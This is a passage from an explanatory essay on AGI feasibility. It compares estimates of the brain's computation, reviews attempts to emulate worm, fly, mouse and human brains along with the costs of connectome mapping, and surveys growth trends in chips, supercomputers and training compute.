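This alone reduces the estimate by a factor of about 240. Byrnes also sees no need to pair each of five past moments at the synapse with each of five at the branch, because a program can keep a running record of the neuron's state. That removes most of a factor of 25. He takes off roughly another factor of ten because most synapses are silent at any moment. The result is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 50,000 times lower than the original figure of 10^21. He asks readers not to treat this as his own estimate of what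 a brain needs, since he meant only to show that the argument for 10^21 fails. In a note added in December 2025, he says he is more confident than ever that it does.

Carlsmith reports a similar argument from the AI researcher Dario Amodei. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that adding each one takes 1 FLOP, and that checking whether the total is large enough for the neuron to fire takes 10. The neuron then needs 1,010 FLOP per update. If it has ten branches that each do a similar check, it needs only 1,120. A neuron can't have more branches than inputs, so even the most elaborate branching increases the computation only about twelvefold. The argument is weaker for a program that otherwise does nothing between spikes, because the branches may need updating even when few inputs arrive.

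Dettmers's figures for particular types of cell raise another problem. About 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, with only 15 or so inputs each. His method gives 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for these cells in total. For the 100 million Purkinje cells, which he says have 100,000 synapses and 10,000 branches each, it gives 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. So about 0.1% of the brain's neurons would do more than 10,000 times as much computing as the granule cells. Dettmers accepts that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation. Yet doctors have described a few people born without a cerebellum, including a woman in China who learned to walk and talk, although late and with some difficulty. If he is right, human-level intelligence evidently doesn't need most of the brain's computation.

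The omissions may also matter less than Dettmers thinks. By his own account, changes in proteins and genes mostly serve demands that last minutes to hours. If representing these changes took a million extra operations per neuron each minute, the whole brain would need only about 1.4 × 10^15 more FLOP/s. The brain's energy use is also a problem for his estimate. If each of his operations erased just one bit, the brain's efficiency would be within a factor of seven of Landauer's limit, but real cells seem to be at least 100,000 times less efficient than the limit.

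Dettmers anticipates the reply that better algorithms could do the job with less computation, and calls it arrogant because nobody knows how the brain learns. He argues that evolution must have optimised the brain thoroughly because it uses so much energy, and the number of neurons an animal can have depends on how much it can eat. But evolution optimised the brain to save food while computing with neurons, which is different from minimising the number of arithmetic operations. A cheap calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers far faster than a person, with a tiny fraction of the brain's hardware. The brain's methods may be hard to beat for the many human abilities that are nothing like multiplication. Even so, the computation needed to simulate a brain is an upper limit on what AGI needs, and Dettmers treats it as a lower limit.

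About five years later, Dettmers stood by his view and added that AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers, mostly because of the limits of chips. But by AGI he means a system that makes no "silly" mistakes. He said he would largely agree with a colleague's more optimistic forecast if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Operations per second | What it assumes about neurons |
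|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^14 | Short programs can do the work of neural tissue, and the retina is typical |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 to 10^16 | Reproducing what a region does is enough |
| Carlsmith, counting spikes | 10^13 to 10^17 | A spike at a synapse is worth 1 to 100 FLOP |
| AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Brains balance computing and communication as computers do |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | Every neuron and synapse needs its own model |
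| Dettmers | 10^21 | Every synapse interacts with every branch of its neuron |
| Beniaguev's network, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2 × 10^21 | Each neuron needs a seven-layer network |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10^25 | The chemistry inside each cell matters |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10^43 | The random motion of molecules matters |

The lower estimates are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rates and would all be wrong if that method is wrong. The estimates based on the retina, energy and communication are more independent, so their rough agreement on 10^14 to 10^17 is better evidence, though each depends on a questionable comparison.

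The biomedical engineer Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, predicts that the estimates will keep rising. He compares neuroscience with astronomy in the age of rockets, when people learned to travel further but discovered even faster how large the universe was. Futurists count how many transistors would match a brain's neurons, he says, while neuroscientists keep finding that a neuron does far more than a transistor. The list of known mechanisms has certainly grown, but the estimates have not always risen with it. Carlsmith's preferred 10^15 in 2020 was lower than the 2 × 10^16 that Kurzweil gave in 1999. Newly discovered details raise the requirement only if they change what the brain can do, and more accurate measurements, such as of firing rates, can reduce it.

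### Running, training and finding the design

All of these figures are for the computation needed to run a finished mind. Carlsmith warns that a computer would also need enough memory, and storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. More important, someone has to produce the program first, which adds two further requirements.

Training a system can cost vastly more than using it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, which needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. For a brain, the nearest equivalent is growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the first twenty years of life come to

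10^15 × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Carlsmith's full range gives a total between 6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^25. Developers have already trained language models with more than the middle figure, but those models lack the inborn design a child starts with.

The cost of finding that design is the hardest of the three to estimate. Evolution is the only process known to have done it, and a crude calculation suggests how much work that involved. Soil contains about 4 × 10^20 roundworms at any time. If each has 7,000 connections that carry one signal per second, at 1 FLOP per signal, then over 600 million years their nervous systems perform

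4 × 10^20 × 7,000 × 1.9 × 10^16 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^40 FLOP

This is nearly 10^17 times as much computation as a human upbringing, even though it counts only worms and leaves out simulating their bodies and surroundings. If engineers had to repeat such a search, it would hardly matter whether a brain runs at 10^15 or 10^21 FLOP/s.

Engineers almost certainly don't have to repeat evolution's search. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and most of those worms contributed nothing to the human brain. Engineers can also start from existing brains and from mathematics, and can discard a bad idea without waiting a generation. Kurzweil thinks that even evolution's last step was small, and estimates that the genetic differences between people and their primate ancestors amount to a few tens of thousands of bytes. He doesn't explain how he got this number, and it would help only somebody who already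 had the equivalent of an ape's brain. Nobody can simply convert the engineers' own search into FLOP, because it takes researchers' time and depends on undiscovered ideas.

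## Attempts to copy real brains

Copying a brain would spare engineers the search for a design, because evolution has already found one. Researchers would have to map a brain's wiring, record what its neurons do, and write a program that reproduces both. They have tried this with several animals. The maps have become much larger and cheaper, but nobody has yet built a model that can do everything the animal does, even for a worm.

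### The worm

In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first connectome of any animal, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed them under an electron microscope and traced each neuron from one photograph to the next with coloured pens, because their computer had too little memory (64 kilobytes) to do the job. The project took 15 years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the result combined parts of five worms and listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

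Forty years later there is still no faithful working model of the worm, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds to its inputs, and both are very hard to measure in a worm. Most of its neurons seem to send graded signals instead of spikes. To measure a neuron's voltage directly, researchers have to cut open an immobilised worm, and they can record from only a few cells at a time. They can film many neurons at once with fluorescent markers, but the best recordings cover only about half of the neurons, for a few minutes. A crawling worm also swings its head nearly twice the head's width every second, so software loses track of which neuron is which. A shortage of computing power can't explain the lack of a model. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model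 neurons, and the worm has only 302.

The diagram also leaves out signals that don't pass through synapses. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Even between two worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ.

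Modellers have filled these gaps with guesses and fitting. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. But many of the model's electrical properties come from other species, and in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the muscles without feedback from the body. BAAIWorm (2024) includes this feedback, and its simulated worm zigzags towards food. It has only 136 neurons, and its developers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. This resemblance doesn't show that the synapses match those of a real worm, because quite different settings can produce the same activity, as in the crab's stomach circuit.

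Other researchers have trained neural networks to predict the worm's recorded activity instead of modelling its biology. With data from 284 worms, Quilee Simeon and colleagues could predict about 20 steps ahead, each of 0.7 seconds. Doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. From this, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps would take 30 times as much data, or about 8,400 worms. This seems to assume that dividing the error by nine lets the model predict nine times further ahead, since 30 is 4.9 doublings and 1.57^4.9 ≈ 9. If small errors grow exponentially, as they do in weather forecasts, the estimate is far too low.

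### A fruit fly's wiring as a program

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and then people corrected its mistakes. Mineault (2026) estimates in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that this proofreading took 33 person-years for the first version. That fits Schons's figure of 20 to 30 minutes per fly neuron, or 23 to 35 years of full-time work for the whole brain.

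The same year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model, using about the simplest neuron that still produces spikes. Its voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = V_rest − V + I

where I is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

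w_ij = c · s_j · n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses, s_j is +1 if neuron j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, and c is a constant. Every neuron had the same threshold and the same τ. Mineault says that the researchers fitted just one number, c, by trial and error.

It is surprising that such a crude model works. When its sugar-sensing neurons were activated, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons take part in grooming the antennae, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of its predictions. So for some behaviours the wiring contains much of the relevant information, and a model can leave out the chemistry inside each cell.

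These were favourable cases, though, because feeding and grooming are reflexes in which a signal takes a fairly short route from the senses to the muscles. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent so that it wouldn't interfere, and that the model did not learn, fly, sing or socialise.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

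The technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed information about taste or dust to the model's sensory neurons and read the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. One of these neurons set the walking speed, and two others set the steering. Programs that had already learned to imitate real flies then moved the legs. Eon's engineers chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and they admit that the visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative".

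*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that almost any controller would make this body look lifelike. A script with three rules (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce a similar video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn commands from the brain into leg movements. Eon's model included none of these neurons. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. The critics answered that, on this view, any model with some real wiring is a partial upload, so Shiu's model was one before Eon used it.

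An experiment published soon afterwards supports the critics. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached a network based on the worm's connectome to the fly's body and trained a second network to translate between them. The fly walked, but worms have no legs, so the walking had to come from the training and not from the worm's wiring. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the result illustrates a pitfall of using deep learning to model biology.

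The same doubt applies to other trained models. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's connectome as the layout of a controller for a virtual body. In September 2026 hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault found that most of the projects whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from the senses to the muscles, and the hobbyist who posted the Beat Saber video said his fly had learned one track and could play no others. When people train a model this heavily, its success shows little about the connectome unless a different wiring does worse after the same training.

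### A fly without training

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this problem by not training any part of their model. They used a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and kept the settings of Shiu's model. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turned the activity of the leg motor neurons into steps. They then let 20 simulated flies search nine arenas with 32 odour sources hidden behind walls.

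| Version of the model | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

In the shuffled version, each neuron kept its number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory effect, but had different partners. Both versions had the same body and rules, so the large gap between them must come from the pattern of the wiring. When the team replayed the successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, the fly reached only 2% of the sources, so it hadn't just been following a lucky path.

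Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known functions, writing down beforehand what would count as success, and seven passed. The failures show what a wiring diagram lacks. For example, a large neuron called the giant fibre normally makes a fly jump away from danger, but in the model it could not activate the motor neuron for the jump, because it supplies only 0.5% of that neuron's input through chemical synapses. Most of the real connection is electrical and doesn't appear in the map. When the team added the electrical connection by hand, the pathway worked.

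The model also failed to reproduce how a fly's brain responds to smells. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the cells in one layer of the mushroom body, but in the model it activated 68%, and two different odours produced nearly the same pattern. The team had to reduce one class of synapses to 15% of their apparent strength to get a realistic response. They also found that the model treated a pair of inhibitory neurons as excitatory because software had misidentified the chemical those neurons release.

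The simulated fly's success at finding odours is the best evidence so far that a connectome can produce useful behaviour without training. But the result comes from a recent preprint, and the simulated fly may not navigate the way real flies do. For example, a neuron that turns a living fly towards one side would turn the simulated fly towards the other. The model falls short as an emulation, which has to produce the right behaviour in the same way the real brain does.

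Better maps of nervous systems should help attempts to copy brains. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, which suggests that much of the control of behaviour happens in local circuits. In September, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and researchers can now use it to compare the wiring of the two sexes.

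### From fish to mice

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so scientists can film activity in nearly all of it. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in a single fish as it behaved, then scanned the same fish's brain to map its wiring. Few datasets include both activity and wiring from the same animal, and they are very valuable because modellers can use them to check whether the wiring predicts the activity.

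Researchers have densely mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, only 0.2% of a mouse brain, after filming its neurons while the mouse watched videos. People have proofread only a small fraction of the cells. A mouse neuron is much larger and more branched than a fly's and can take 40 hours or more to proofread. At 40 hours each, proofreading all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million years of full-time work, which is infeasible without automation.

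Computer models of the mouse brain have grown much faster than the maps. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, describes a model of a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. About 50,000 neurons in the centre have realistic shapes and electrical properties, and simpler ones surround them. In November 2025 the institute and Japanese researchers ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. But nobody has mapped the whole cortex at the level of synapses, so the researchers had to fill in the detailed wiring using rules based on partial data. The run showed that a computer can handle a model of this size, but it did not show that the model is right.

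### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The best-known attempts to simulate a mammal's brain fell far short of their promises. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, using an IBM supercomputer. In a 2009 talk, he said people could build a detailed model of the human brain within ten years. The Swiss government provided most of the project's money, roughly 20 million Swiss francs a year in its later period.

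Its main result came in 2015, when Markram and more than 80 colleagues published a model of a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. The model had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of real neurons in detail, but they had no connectome, so a program placed the cells and connected them by statistical rules. The model reproduced several experimental findings that they had not fitted it to, but it did not see, learn or control anything. The project ended in December 2024 without a model of a whole mouse brain at this level of detail, let alone a human one.

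In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, as one of its flagship research programmes. The announced budget was about €1 billion over ten years, and the stated goal was to simulate a complete human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists threatened a boycott in an open letter. Many of them thought a simulation on this scale was premature and the project was badly run. After mediation, the project replaced its leadership and turned mainly to building tools for other researchers.

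The Human Brain Project had spent about €607 million by the time it ended in 2023, of which the EU paid €406 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, two brain-inspired computers, a shared digital platform called EBRAINS and thousands of papers, but no simulated human brain.

Some of this was useful science, and because the project dropped its original goal early, its failure to reach that goal is only weak evidence about what is possible. But the project never had enough money to collect the data that a faithful copy needs. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a single mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, at least ten times what the Human Brain Project spent in total. Markram's approach was to build the model first and use statistical rules in place of the missing measurements. His critics seem to have been right that the measurements should have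 come first.

### Eighty-six billion simplified neurons

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train most AI models. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would take about ten hours at that rate.

The model copied very little of an actual brain. Schons says the team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members. He calls the scan a million times coarser than a cell, which is about right by volume, so it could show the main bundles of fibres between regions but no individual connections. The team also limited each neuron to about 600 synapses on average, while a real one has several thousand.

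The researchers compared the simulation's output with MRI recordings of blood flow in the brain, and it matched well when the brain was at rest. This is a weak test, because each point in such a recording averages over a huge number of neurons. Many different wirings could give the same average, just as many different conversations could produce the same level of noise in a restaurant. The simulation did not think or talk, and there was no reason to expect it to, because the right number of neurons is of little use without the right wiring.

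### Why data is the main limit

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, concludes that the main barrier is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The comparison between species supports this. A consumer graphics card can run a simulation of a whole fly brain, but researchers still have not emulated the worm's much smaller one. If processing power were the main limit, they would have emulated the worm decades ago, then the fly, and would now be struggling with the mouse.

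Hardware matters for simulating larger brains, more because of memory and communication than arithmetic. Even with simple neurons, a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest single chips in 2025 held 0.288 terabytes. Chips that share the work must exchange signals constantly, and the Fudan simulation ran slowly mainly because its processors were waiting for messages. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 current GPUs, and AI companies already operate far more than that.

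The data are much harder to get. Schons allows up to 10,000 adjustable values for a fairly simple model neuron, which makes nearly 10^15 for a human brain. A language model also has an enormous number of adjustable values, but its developers can use any that produce good answers. To copy a brain, researchers have to find the values that brain actually has, or at least ones that make the copy work the same way.

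Scanning dead tissue doesn't reveal most of these numbers, and recording from living tissue is limited by physics as well as money. Electrodes damage brain tissue as they go in, and light doesn't travel far through it. Recording methods have improved greatly, but Schons doesn't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the near future. Researchers will have to infer what a neuron does from its shape, its connections and the proteins it contains. They could learn to do this in fish and flies, where they can measure both structure and activity. They could then apply the method to mice and people, though nobody has shown that it works.

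Faster computers alone therefore won't produce an emulation. For Kurzweil's argument to cover this route, laboratory methods would have to improve exponentially too.

Progress may have been slow partly because so few people work on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are directly trying to emulate brains. A larger effort might therefore speed up progress a good deal, and the slow record so far is weak evidence that the problem gets harder as researchers advance.

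### Which details matter

The amount of data an emulation needs depends on how much biology it can leave out. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann were already asking in 2013 what researchers would need to know besides the wiring. Researchers still don't agree on an answer. Schons would include at least the wiring, accurate neural activity, some cells other than neurons, chemical signals such as hormones, and the changes in wiring that come with learning. No existing model has all of these.

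*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares brain emulation with software that runs old Nintendo games on a laptop. The software is reliable because its programmers reproduced the logic of the console's chips and could ignore details such as the colour of its case. Nobody can yet say which parts of a neuron an emulation must reproduce and which it can ignore.

Readers of that article debated how exact a copy must be. One pointed out that artificial neural networks still work after engineers delete many of their connections or round off their numbers, and argued that brains should tolerate errors at least as well because they evolved to work in noisy conditions. Another replied that this holds only for independent errors, and gave LSD as a counterexample. About a microgram of it in the brain, or very roughly ten molecules per synapse, can change a person's whole experience because it acts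 on the same type of receptor everywhere.

The reply seems right, and it explains why random mistakes in tracing may do little harm, while a mistake about a whole class of cells can ruin a model. Minnick's fly had this problem with smell. But there are far fewer classes than cells, so errors about classes are easier to find and correct, and experiments on small pieces of tissue could reveal many of them.

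### What a map costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. The fish project has cost over $10 million since 2019 for a brain of about 100,000 neurons, which agrees with the second figure. The price therefore fell by a factor of 165 in about 39 years:

log₂(165) ≈ 7.4 halvings, or one every 5.3 years

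A further hundredfold fall, to $1, would take another 6.6 halvings, or 35 years.

| Price per neuron | Mouse connectome | Human connectome | Date at the long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion | 2025 |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion | 2043 |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion | 2060 |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million | 2095 |

The first row is too optimistic for mammals. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost $86 trillion, most of the world economy's annual output. Starting from $1,000 per neuron would also delay each of the later dates by nearly 18 years.

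*State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a price of about $1 by 2030, thirty years ahead of the long-run trend, which would require the price to halve every nine months. This is more plausible than it sounds, because the long-run rate is an average across very different methods, and a new method can cut the price sharply. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell nearly a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, after new machines replaced the ones the Human Genome Project had used.

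Three techniques are supposed to do the same for connectomes. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, is an AI system that has learned what real neurons look like. When tracing software proposes to join two fragments, PATHFINDER checks whether the result is a plausible neuron. Schons says it reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would cut the cost of a mouse neuron from $1,000 to about $12.

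The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier. It gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which antibodies then stain in different colours, so software can recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell. The third technique, expansion microscopy, soaks brain tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies and swells it to up to twenty times its original size. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve synapses that once required an electron microscope, and dyes can show which proteins each synapse contains. The protein information may matter more than the price, because it is some of the data that a plain wiring diagram lacks.

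Proofreading accounts for over 95% of the Wellcome Trust's estimate for the mouse, so automating it would remove most of the cost. But the remaining $200 million to $300 million for imaging still comes to $3 or $4 per neuron. Reaching $1 per neuron would therefore require much cheaper imaging as well as nearly free proofreading. Each human neuron would cost more than a mouse neuron, because a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons but about 3,000 times the volume to scan. The price seems likely to fall steeply over the next few years, but $1 per neuron by 2030 seems optimistic, and very optimistic for human tissue.

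Even at $1 per neuron, mapping the human connectome would cost $86 billion, and Schons's target for it is one cent per neuron. At full resolution, the map would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression. It would show the wiring of one dead brain but lack most of the numbers needed to simulate it.

### What copying can show about AGI

The Allen Institute, which Paul Allen co-founded, now describes human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", though probably a few decades away. It reports estimates of three to eight years for emulating the brains of the fly and the zebrafish. Schons suggests that a mouse brain could be emulated in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human brain in the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human date could easily come 20 to 50 years later. Even his optimistic date falls after 2045, so Allen and Greaves were probably right that copying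 a brain would not produce human-level AI by then. Their suggestion that it would still look remote in 2100 is much less certain.

Faster progress in AI might shorten these estimates, as PATHFINDER has already done for proofreading. Schons doubts the reduction will be dramatic, because much of the work is handling tissue, and computers can't make chemicals soak into a brain much faster.

A working emulation of a human brain would show that AGI is possible, because it would itself be an AGI. It would not need to preserve anyone's memories or personality. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, and such a generic mind could still do the full range of intellectual tasks. Models of simpler animals' brains provide weaker evidence of the same kind. A simplified model of a fly's wiring can navigate to a smell, which counts a little against Landgrebe and Smith,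 though they could fairly reply that this is a tiny part of what a fly does.

Failure to copy a brain would show much less than success. Researchers can't yet copy a worm's nervous system because they can't measure the properties of its neurons well enough, but building an AI system doesn't require those measurements. The difficulty with the worm is a good reason to doubt that faster computers alone will produce a copy of a human brain, but a poor reason to think that machines can't match human abilities. Even a perfect copy of a worm would lack those abilities, and the programs that come closest to having them weren't made by copying brains.

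## Records of hardware growth and its limits

The part of Kurzweil's reply about hardware is easier to test than the part about knowledge, because engineers have measured computer performance for decades and estimates of the brain's computing power provide a target in the same units. Faster computers have done little to help researchers copy a worm, but AI developers can use almost as many operations as they can pay for.

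"Computing power grows exponentially" can refer to the number of transistors on a chip, the chip's speed, the operations a dollar buys, the power of the world's largest computer, or the operations used to train one AI model. All of these have grown exponentially, but their doubling times range from about five months to two years or more.

### Transistors and chips

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years, which has been about right since. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, has 80 billion, which is 25 doublings in 51 years.

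But the H100 also covers nearly 70 times the area of the 4004. The number of transistors per square millimetre therefore doubled only every 2.7 years, and the rest of the growth came from making bigger chips. The machines that print chips can't print much larger ones. Nvidia built its next generation, Blackwell (2024), from two chips joined together. Each has 104 billion transistors, only 30% more than the H100 two years earlier. This is only one generation, but the small increase fits the common view that Moore's law is slowing. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* notes that physics limits how small a transistor can be.

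The speed of AI chips has grown faster than their transistor counts, because designers have specialised them for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined Nvidia's chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. In the fastest chips, the number of operations per second on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. The rate for 64-bit numbers, which scientists often need but AI developers don't, doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years. Memory size and speed doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

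"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, implies much faster progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares 16-bit operations on older chips with 4-bit operations on newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent growth rate. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so part of the apparent gain comes from less precise arithmetic.

### Operations per dollar

A faster chip helps less if it costs more. In an early study, Epoch AI, the research institute that published *Trends in AI* (2026), examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that the number of operations per second a dollar could buy doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used.

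Epoch AI's newer series tracks what buyers spent on AI chips from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. Growth was uneven, however. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

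Part of a chip's price is the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Google pays roughly what its chip costs to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay a large profit margin. More competition could therefore bring a one-time improvement in performance per dollar without any advance in technology.

### The largest machines and training runs

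The performance of the largest AI supercomputers has grown much faster than that of their individual chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so better chips seem to account for half the growth.

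That overstates the contribution of technology, since better chips also cost more. The hardware cost of these systems grew 1.9-fold a year:

2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.32

A fixed budget would therefore have bought only about 32% more performance each year. On a logarithmic scale, which is the right one for comparing growth rates, rising spending accounts for 70% of the growth. Rising power use accounts for a similar share, since the systems' power needs doubled every year while their performance per watt improved by 34% a year. Without more money or power, the largest machine would have doubled in performance about every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

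Training compute has grown even faster, about fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, so the compute a dollar buys has grown by only about 43% a year. Compute has also grown partly because training runs have become longer, by an estimated 1.4-fold a year according to Epoch AI. It estimates that runs will reach about nine months by around 2027, after which it makes economic sense to start again on newer equipment. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

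The table's last column shows how long each quantity would take to grow a millionfold at its measured rate.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth of Nvidia's AI chips, to 2025 | 1.23× | 3.3 to 3.4 years | 67 years |
| Operations per dollar, GPUs of 2006–2021 | 1.33× | 2.46 years | 49 years |
| Moore's law | 1.41× | 2 years | 40 years |
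| Largest conventional supercomputer, 1994–2023 | 1.45× | 1.87 years | 37 years |
| Operations per dollar, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 35 years |
| 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best AI chips, to 2025 | 1.62× | 1.43 years | 29 years |
| Largest AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months | 15 years |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 9 years |

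### A millionfold mistake

Suppose matching the brain turns out to take a million times more computation than people had assumed. A million is about 2^20, so hardware has to double 20 more times. This delays AGI by 40 years if each doubling takes two years, or by 20 years if each takes one. If growth stops after 15 doublings, hardware will have improved about 33,000-fold and will remain too slow by a factor of 30.

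The fast rates at the bottom of the table can't continue long enough to cover a gap this size. If speed grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest machine would need 15 years to become a million times faster. Its cost would grow by a factor of about 16,000 and its power use by about 35,000. xAI's Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. Its successor in 2040 would cost about $110 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and use about three times as much electricity as the world now generates.

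A more realistic calculation assumes that spending grows for a while and then levels off. If the trend for the largest machines lasts until 2030, it provides a hundredfold gain. The remaining factor of 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings, or another 33 years at two and a half years each, so the millionfold gain arrives in about 2063.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the price of computation will level off after falling about a millionfold from its 2020 level. If she is right, cheaper chips could just close a millionfold gap between the computing power affordable in 2020 and what the brain requires, but not a gap ten times larger. If the brain's demands are near the limit of what hardware can provide, small errors in estimating that limit therefore matter far more than small errors in estimating the doubling time.

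### The brain estimates and the machines of 2026

A gap of a million is realistic. Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain is a million times Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10^15.

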